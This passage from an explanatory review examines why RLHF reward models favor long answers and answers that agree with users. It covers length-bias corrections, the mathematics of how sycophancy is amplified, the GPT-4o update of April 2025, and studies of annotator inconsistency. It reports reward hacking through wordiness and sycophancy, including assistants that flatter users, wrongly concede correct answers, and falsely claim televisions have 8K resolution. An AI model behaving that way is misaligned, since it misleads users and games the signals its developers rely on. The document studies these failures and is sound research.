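The length-only reward did about as well as the reward models. However, the win rates came from OpenAI models prompted to choose as people would, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these judges may share the bias toward longer answers. AI judges still generally rated longer medical answers higher in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026).

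The judges considered more than length, though. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won less often than the 118-token answers from length-only training, so training for length must have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty blocks easy ways to fill space, such as repetition, so the model has to become more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens but won only 53% of the time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model learned little beyond length from the reward models than that the judges wanted length for its own sake.

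### Clicks, upvotes and labels nobody chose

If the preference for length came from paid annotators comparing answers side by side, reward models trained on other labels shouldn't have it. Singhal and colleagues' datasets allow a rough test. For each prompt, the researchers generated eight answers and measured the correlation between length and reward.

| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
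| Source of the labels | Human comparisons | Synthetic | Upvotes |
| Pairs where the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 80% | 70% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 73.1% | 61.9% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | 0.62 | −0.09 |

All three sources produced reward models that favored long answers, so no single elicitation format explains the effect. The reason may differ by source. Stack Exchange readers may upvote thorough answers, and a model told to be unhelpful may write less. The side-by-side format could also have contributed to the 55.7% on WebGPT, but the comparison can't show how much because the datasets contain different questions and answers.

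Whether longer answers earn more reward also depends on what raters are judging. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, and its scores fell slightly as answers got longer (a correlation of about −0.3). Reinforcement learning with that model did not lengthen answers, probably because a brief refusal is often the most harmless reply.

The last two rows of the table show the results of the obvious remedy, balancing the data by length. The researchers discarded pairs until the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter, and they did the same for other differences in length. On WebGPT this removed the correlation, but accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing, so the reward model had evidently learned little from the human comparisons except length.

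Balancing worked best on Stack. The new reward model still predicted upvotes fairly well, and the language model trained with it wrote 148-token answers, shorter than those it wrote before any reinforcement learning. The simulated judges preferred the 148-token answers to the 257-token answers from ordinary training 57% of the time.

On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. Balancing removes the link between length and the label but leaves length correlated with other features. If the reward model has learned to give higher scores for specific examples, and answers with more examples are usually longer, its scores will still rise with length. The correlation doesn't show whether the model is rewarding features like these, which could be reasonable, or length itself.

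### When the extra words are worth having

Some of the preference for longer answers is surely a preference for their content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most AI judges favored longer answers and one favored concise ones, but all five preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separated the amount of information in an answer from its other merits, and found that a weaker judge was more easily swayed by copied-and-pasted text.

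People don't always favor the longer answer either. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and AI judgments across several languages, found that people slightly preferred longer answers. This preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. The researchers suspect that the longest answers contained gibberish, because the models wrote poorly in some of the languages. If so, people were reading the extra text and not just responding to its length.

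This part of the length effect reflects a real difference in quality. Someone who asks about a drug's side effects wants to know all the important ones, and listing them takes space. A correction that removed every advantage of length would make the reward model worse at recognizing a complete answer.

### When length misleads people

Length can also make an answer seem better than it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's answer with an explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the explanation's length and how certain it sounded, but kept the answer the same. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. People judged one answer at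 a time, so this effect doesn't depend on seeing a shorter answer beside it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that people rated an answer more highly and relied on it more when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. The study tested the presence of an explanation, which is not quite the same as length.

The best evidence on side-by-side comparison comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practicing lawyers compared pairs of legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. The better document was nearly always the longer one. In a follow-up, the researchers regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones by about as much as they had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, and the better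 document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

A simple model gives an idea of how much length contributed. Suppose length adds L to the better document's chance of winning when it is longer and subtracts L when it is shorter, while everything else adds Q. Then

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437,

which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length would account for about two-thirds of the better document's original advantage. Yang and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily bias, because the longer versions may contain more useful analysis. Regenerating a document changes more than its length.

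The study also suggests that the format may affect how much length counts. When lawyers from the same pool scored documents separately against detailed rubrics, the better document scored higher only 54.2% of the time, whereas it won 66.9% of all direct comparisons. Yang and colleagues conclude that comparison recovers the intended quality better. But their simple model implies that the better document would win only about 57% of comparisons if both were equally long, which is close to the rubric result. Much of the apparent advantage of comparison could therefore come from length, which a lawyer can see at a glance when two documents are side by side. This is only a possibility, because the 57% estimate has a plausible range of about 51% to 63% and comes from a subset of the pairs.

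Hurried annotators may also use length as a shortcut, which would fit Ghafouri and colleagues' warning about snap judgments under time pressure. But none of these experiments varied how much time annotators had. A direct test would give some annotators one minute per pair and others ten, then compare how often each group picked the longer answer.

### How training turns a slight preference into a strong one

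WebGPT had the weakest preference for length in its labels but the strongest correlation between length and reward. Its labels favored the longer answer 55.7% of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to a score gap of only ln(55.7/44.3), or 0.23. Yet the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, so length could account for about half of the variation in scores among answers to the same prompt.

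These figures are compatible because a correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect. If a reward model learned only the slight preference for length, its scores would differ by small amounts, but all of the differences would follow length. The reward model may have learned the annotators' preference for length without exaggerating it, but failed to learn the other things they cared about. Length would then be the only way for the language model to raise its score.

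Singhal and colleagues found signs of this failure when they followed individual training pairs through several rounds. For most pairs, the reward model gave the two answers nearly equal scores throughout. When it was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, including most of the time when it was confidently wrong. Length is easy to detect and somewhat useful, so a model that cannot easily learn why one explanation is clearer than another can still lower its training loss by using length.

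The problem also occurs in systems without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs, lengthened the WebGPT answers from 100 to 164 tokens.

All this makes a learning artifact likely, but proving that a reward model responds to length itself requires changing length while keeping everything else the same. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) approximates this for any feature of an answer. A language model rewrites the answer to change the feature, then rewrites the result to change it back, and the method compares the rewards of the two rewrites. If the rewriting model also fixes typos, both rewrites have them fixed, whereas comparing the original with its first rewrite would mix the effect of those fixes with the effect of the feature. The method assumes that accidental changes don't depend on the direction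 of the rewrite. This may be a strong assumption for length, since expanding an answer involves inventing material and shortening it involves choosing what to drop.

### Taking length out of the reward

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount of reward for every token. Singhal and colleagues tried a version of this during reinforcement learning. On the RLCD dataset, it shortened the answers but also lowered their win rate. On the other two, training failed to raise the reward.

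Other methods try to capture the effect of length in a separate term and then discard it. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a main reward model with 7 billion parameters alongside a small one with 560 million, using their combined score in the training loss. They gave the small model a higher learning rate and added noise to its input, which obscured the meaning of the text but left its length visible. The small model could then learn the part of the preference that length explains, leaving less of it for the main model to learn. After training, only the main model supplied rewards. ODIN (2024) uses a single reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and keeps only the quality output.

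Both the fixed penalty and ODIN assume that reward rises linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that the relationship is linear only for short answers. In their reward model, the score rose steadily up to about 100 tokens, then leveled off, and sometimes fell a little. A constant penalty that is right for short answers would be too harsh for long ones.

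Their method first trains an ordinary reward model, which still has the bias. It then trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, which produces the curve. Finally, it resumes training the reward model to fit people's preferences while making its scores as uncorrelated as possible with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models, so the curve is updated as the reward model changes.

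On Anthropic's data, the ordinary reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs in which they preferred the longer answer, but only 56.9% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. After the correction, the figures were 73.6% and 65.7%. Overall accuracy barely moved, from 70.1% to 69.8%, because annotators preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, so the loss on those pairs offset the larger gain on the rest. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the improvement. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may depend on length, in which case a correlation of zero is the wrong target.

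A better reward model is of limited use if the final evaluation still favors long answers. AlpacaEval, a benchmark where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, now has a length-controlled win rate. A statistical model predicts the judge's choice partly from the difference in length, and the win rate is then calculated with the length term removed. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), this adjustment made the benchmark harder to manipulate with wordy answers and brought its rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, which are based on human votes. Another version, AdapAlpaca, matches the lengths of the answers before the comparison.

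Length control can also overcorrect. If a model wins because its longer answers include facts that the reference answers lack, the statistical model may attribute some of those wins to length. Matching the lengths avoids that calculation, but it instead measures which model makes better use of the same amount of space.

### Reward models that now penalize length

Developers have trained newer reward models on data chosen to avoid a preference for long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether this worked, using school math problems to hold correctness fixed. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. A reward model that scores answers on correctness should rank each correct answer above the wrong one equally often.

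| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats the wrong one | Wordy correct answer beats the wrong one | Wordy correct answer, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model picked the wordy correct answers because of their length, and could not tell right from wrong when the answers were about equally long. The four newer models instead preferred a wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. A small language model wrote the wordy versions, so some of the penalty may be for clumsy explanation rather than length, but a clumsy correct answer should probably still beat a wrong one.

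The newer models don't penalize length on every task. On the varied prompts of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still tended to rise with length. This is only a correlation, and the longer answers may have had better content, but it suggests that one fixed length adjustment won't suit all tasks.

The last column shows the effect of Fein and colleagues' correction, which changes the reward model's internal activations. They average the activations for wordy correct answers and for concise correct answers, and take the difference between the averages as the direction that represents wordiness. Before the model scores a new answer, they remove the part of its activation h that lies along this direction, replacing h with h − (p · h)p, where p is the direction scaled to length 1. This narrowed the gap between wordy and concise correct answers for every model. When the corrected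 reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new math problems, average accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Corrections for length bias can also fail in use after appearing to work in a test. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published method that removes the overall trend between length and reward. The method cut the average correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 when all prompts were pooled. But training and selection compare answers to the same prompt. In those comparisons, the four newer reward models favored shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the within-prompt correlation was stronger than before.

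Even a correction that shortens answers may have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to length from the reward. At the highest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens instead of 204, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model expressed slightly more confidence in its answers. The same training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence. One likely reason for the added confidence is that expressing doubt makes answers longer, and reward models already tend to score doubt low, as Fein and colleagues found even for correct answers.

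Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, because one way of getting undeserved reward replaces another. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. That would require using the corrected reward to train the language model or select its answers, then measuring other features of the answers as well as their length.

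Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking agreement with the user, among other features. They examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, perhaps because it takes longer to explain to someone why they were wrong. A length penalty could therefore favor agreement, although the researchers detected no significant increase in agreement in their training experiment.

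## Why answers that agree with the user earn more reward

Suppose a user tells an assistant that the sun is yellow when viewed from space and asks for a comment. The assistant can tell him that it is actually white, or it can agree and justify his claim. The second reply is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user said they liked it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five assistants partly on human feedback, so the researchers investigated whether that feedback was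 a cause.

### What the early comparisons rewarded

They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 data. GPT-4 then compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own beliefs. Each feature φ was +1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers fitted a weight α for each feature:

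P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap calculated from named features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win.

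A 6-point advantage corresponds to a score gap of about 0.24. Flattery doesn't explain all of this advantage, because the feature covers the user's preferences as well as his beliefs. Giving a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe and telling him that meat is poisonous both count as matching his preferences.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate agreement with users' valid claims from agreement with their invalid ones. An AI grader identified the claims, judged whether each was valid, and scored each reply on a scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The researchers applied this method to Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared four replies at a time.

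| | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin for agreement, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

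Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Its margin was often largest where the user was right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues reject the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery. Chatbot Arena is a partial exception, because its voters strongly favored agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. The overall margin there rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, while in Anthropic's data it shrank as the stakes rose.

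The researchers suggest that the datasets put people in different roles. A Chatbot Arena voter may pick the reply she enjoys, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more about values. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their questions, their models and the number of replies shown, so the table can't show how much the role matters.

### Persuasive falsehoods against plain corrections

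A reward model can learn to favor agreement in general even from examples where the user was right. To test how a reward model scores replies when the user is wrong, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote or generated three kinds of reply to each. One only corrected the user, one also explained the correction, and one agreed with the user. To make the agreement convincing, they generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

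The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Part of the 95% must therefore come from the sycophantic reply giving an argument when the bare correction gives none. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations more, and a reward model trained on people's judgments may have learned the same tendency.

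Crowdworkers also compared the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections. They tended to prefer the corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the sycophantic replies didn't flatter them. But they had no internet access, so on hard topics they had to judge by which reply sounded more convincing. A reward can therefore come to favor agreement even if the judges have no wish to please anyone, because they can't check the facts.

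Optimizing for the Claude 2 reward had mixed effects. When researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the model deferred less to users' suggested answers and repeated fewer of their mistakes. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model repeated more of users' mistakes and slanted its feedback further toward what they liked. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

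The researchers also put a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user requested an honest answer and the assistant promised one. The reward model then selected less sycophantic answers, even though its weights and the candidate answers were unchanged. It could evidently identify many of the better answers but didn't select them under the ordinary prompt.

### From 55 in 100 to 76 in 100

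A preference of a few points for answers that agree with the user may be enough to produce an assistant that gives in on nearly every question, because training can magnify the preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived how much training can magnify it.

Take a prompt in which the user is wrong. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with him and 0 if it corrects him, and let r be the answer's reward. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the optimization is perfect, the result has a known form, in which each answer's probability is multiplied by e^(βr) and then rescaled:

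new probability = starting probability × e^(βr) / Z.

Here β measures how strongly training pursues reward relative to the penalty, and Z, the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing E for an average over the starting model's answers, the new rate of agreement is E[A·e^(βr)] / Z, and the old rate is E[A]. Since Z is E[e^(βr)], the difference between them is

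change in agreement = (E[A·e^(βr)] − E[A]·E[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, which gives

change in agreement ≈ β · Cov(A, r).

To a first approximation, the rate of agreement grows in proportion to the covariance between agreement and reward under the starting model. Agreement is coded as 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, so this covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers, where p is the starting rate of agreement.

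An illustrative example shows the size of the effect. Suppose judges favor agreeing answers 55 to 45, a score gap of ln(55/45), or 0.2, and reward depends on nothing else. The starting model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Training with β = 10 multiplies the odds by e^(10 × 0.2), or about 7.4, which brings them to 3.2. The trained model agrees about 76% of the time. (The first-order formula gives 72%, which is close even though β isn't small.)

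The reward model reproduces the judges' 55-to-45 split exactly, so the exaggeration comes from the language model, which gets the same slight advantage every time it agrees and has no other way to raise its reward.

Real rewards also depend on accuracy, which favors corrections when the user is wrong. If accuracy gives corrections an advantage of 0.3, the net gap is −0.1, and the same training lowers agreement from 30% to 14%. Under strong training, however, a few sycophantic answers with exceptional scores can raise the rate of agreement even if corrections score better on average, because e^(βr) gives most weight to the highest-scoring answers.

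Most judges can also prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons without the reward favoring agreement on average. The result depends on the average log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing answer, taken over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. Suppose 55% of judges prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% prefer it in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. The average is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about −0.11, so the reward favors correction on average. Developers could therefore offset a mild preference for agreement by including some very good corrections among the answers that annotators compare.

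Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreement on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, choosing the best of N answers by reward increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This may be why Sharma and colleagues saw sycophancy rise on some measures and fall on others, since a single reward model can favor agreement on some prompts and correction on others.

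### Charging for agreement

The same mathematics suggests a correction. On prompts where the user is wrong, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with him. Shapira and colleagues show that the right penalty is

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among its correcting ones. In the illustrative example, m₁/m₀ is e², so λ is 0.2. The penalty cancels the score gap, and agreement stays at 30%. Of all the trained models that agree no more than the starting model did, this one stays closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced. The method therefore gives up as little as possible of whatever else the reward taught.

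It also leaves the original 30% in place, because it only prevents an increase. A developer who wants less agreement than that needs a larger penalty or a better starting model.

The harder requirement is a detector that can tell when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong. If the developer penalized agreement on every prompt, the model would learn to contradict people who are right. The detector also has to keep working as the model is trained against it. A model that loses reward for saying "you're right" may learn to leave out its objection instead, which is harder to detect.

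Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and got less sycophantic answers when choosing the best of several. That result supports the general approach, but not the claim that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one would.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

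The best-known example of the problem is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

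OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

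Shapira's formula shows how a change in the weights of the reward signals could increase agreement. In an illustrative case, the main signal favors corrections by 0.3 and the thumbs signal favors agreement by 0.6. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the combined gap is −0.21, and training with β = 10 lowers the model's agreement rate from 30% to 5%. If it has 40%, the gap is +0.06, and the same training raises the rate from 30% to 44%. A developer who adjusts the weights gradually may see no problem until the gap turns positive.

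OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its reward signals, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither account describes a test in which the company removed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and kept the other changes. The thumbs data probably contributed, since OpenAI notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, but its share of the effect is unknown.

OpenAI's tests before release did not prevent the problem. The model generally did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the old model. These users seemed to like it. But this test relied on much the same kind of user judgment as the new reward signal, so a model trained on that signal was bound to do well.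 Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive, and later called that decision wrong.

Afterwards the company said it would add sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations, block releases over behavior problems even when user tests look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let interested users try new models in an optional early phase. In its first account, the company promised to weight "long-term user satisfaction" heavily but didn't say how it would measure it.

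### What a thumbs-up asks

A thumbs-up differs from a paid annotator's comparison in almost every aspect of how it is collected. The rater is the user who wrote the prompt, and the answer may have flattered her. She sees only one answer, reacts immediately without guidelines, and usually cannot check what the answer says. She also decides whether to click, so the data overrepresent whatever moves people to do so.

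A user might ask whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant and get an answer that praises her loyalty and her plan but doesn't mention that she could lose everything. She may have asked because she didn't know the risks, and she sees no second answer that would reveal the omission. She will probably click to approve the answer, and the developer will record that click the same way as a click for sound advice.

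Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers. A judge who shares the user's misconception will mistake the agreeing answer for the correct one, and a judge who wrote the prompt is certain to share it. The conjecture fits the high margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts. To test it properly, researchers would have both the prompt writers and strangers judge the same answers.

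Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, proposes replacing the question "which is better?" with "what is wrong?". Cheng argues that people can identify errors one by one, whereas "better" combines many qualities, and people can easily judge by whether they agree with an answer instead of assessing those qualities. The paper reports no experiment. The new question might help paid annotators who know the subject, but a user who believes the sun is yellow will report the correction as an error.

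### Whether people want to be agreed with

If users consistently rate flattering answers higher, they may simply like them, and a reward model that learns this has learned something true about people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants that measured how much users like flattering answers.

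In the first study, people read about a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They imagined being the poster and read an AI reply that sided with either the poster or the Reddit users. In the second, people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. Each participant saw only one version and rated it on a seven-point scale.

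| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Each figure is a difference from the other version's average. The 9% is probably an upper estimate of the effect of flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot that disapproved of the user, not a balanced one. In the second experiment, some users may have been right about their conflicts, in which case the disapproving chatbot gave them worse advice. The first experiment partly avoids this problem, since outsiders had judged the poster at fault, and it found the same 9%. Its participants only imagined the conflict, so mentally taking the user's side may be enough to produce the preference.

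The effect on willingness to return complicates OpenAI's plan. If long-term satisfaction is measured by whether people keep coming back, that measure may reward the same behavior as the thumbs-up button.

Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective and fair about as often as the other one. They apparently took its agreement for an honest assessment that happened to favor them. A person can therefore rate a sycophantic answer highly without wanting flattery, because she mistakes it for the outside opinion she wanted.

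*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) supports this distinction with an experiment that asked people twice. The researchers first trained two shopping assistants on ratings from a language model that played the shopper. One assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated shopper had found out whether the product met her needs. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the assistant.

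| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have found the assistants equally good. The first assistant had learned to exaggerate. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Its users liked hearing this but changed their minds once they learned the truth. Their immediate ratings were not significantly related to how well the purchases had served them.

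The high rating for the exaggerating assistant did not reflect a stable value by the test used earlier. The same people withdrew it as soon as they learned the relevant fact, so it depended on when the researchers asked. Liang and colleagues' remedy changes that timing by showing judges a simulated outcome before they rate the conversation.

Advice about a quarrel is harder to correct this way. A buyer can check whether a television has a feature, but a woman who excluded her sister from a wedding has no comparable fact to show her she was wrong. Flattery may even change the later judgment. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became more convinced that they were right, so they might later have judged the flattering advice to be accurate.

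Comparing users with outsiders doesn't settle the matter either. Across 11 models from 2025 and earlier, AI replies described the poster as not at fault in 51% of the cases where Reddit users had blamed him. But the Reddit users were judging the poster's behavior, not the replies, and someone who thinks he behaved badly might still prefer that an assistant tell him so gently.

Some of the preference for agreement is surely real. A person who has just lost her job may want comfort before an analysis of her mistakes, and may still be glad of it a month later. The evidence that the rest is an artifact is clearest for factual questions, because people withdraw their approval when they learn the truth. The experiments show that people like personal validation in the moment and are influenced by it. To find out whether they endorse it on reflection, researchers would have to ask them again weeks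 later, with a more critical answer beside the first.

### Agreement in rubrics and recent models

AI judges may still reward answers that agree with the user, even though the judges aren't the ones being flattered. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on rubrics that emphasized 20 such values and on rubrics that emphasized their opposites.

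After 1,000 training steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the other models. The gap appeared for all 20 values and grew throughout training, as Shapira's formula would predict for a small difference in reward. But the researchers had picked these values because they expected them to favor sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

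The same study tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so developers can evidently train models that almost never give in to such messages, although many models still do. On average, the rate was 34.2% with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% with users who signaled that they were open to being challenged.

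Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus but 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore agree with them more than it did in tests where it knew nothing about them.

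## The same annotator asked twice

If an annotator's judgment reflects a stable value, she should judge the same item roughly the same way when she sees it again. Developers usually can't check this because they rarely show an annotator the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for people who had judged the same or nearly the same item more than once.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people chat with 21 language models. Participants had no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate 150 requests to an AI, from 0 for completely benign to 100 for maximally harmful. Most of the requests were borderline by design.

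Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning, where 1 means identical. They required a similarity of 0.90 in PRISM and 0.70 in PluriHarms, which has no exact repeats. They called a pair of similar items inconsistent if one person's scores for the two differed by 15 points or more.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
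| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Some of the contradictions are extreme. One PRISM annotator saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

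### Why the median and the total disagree

In PRISM, the median annotator's inconsistency rate is nearly three times the rate for all pairs together. That can happen if a few consistent people contribute most of the pairs. Suppose one person contributes 80 pairs, none inconsistent, and three others contribute one inconsistent pair each. The overall rate is 3 in 83, or under 4%, but the median person's rate is 100%.

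The 56% more likely comes from a different set of pairs. In a robustness check at the same 0.90 threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues report 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. They also mention that in earlier drafts they found at least one inconsistency in only 26.55% of PRISM annotators. If that figure describes the 683 pairs, the median annotator had no inconsistent pairs.

The larger set may contain many pairs that aren't repeats. PRISM participants opened each conversation by rating up to four models' answers to the same prompt. The dataset's totals imply about 42,000 pairs of such answers, close to the size of the larger set. If pairs were matched mainly by prompt, many of the "inconsistencies" are people giving different scores to different answers, as the task intended. The 56% is therefore poor evidence that the typical annotator is inconsistent.

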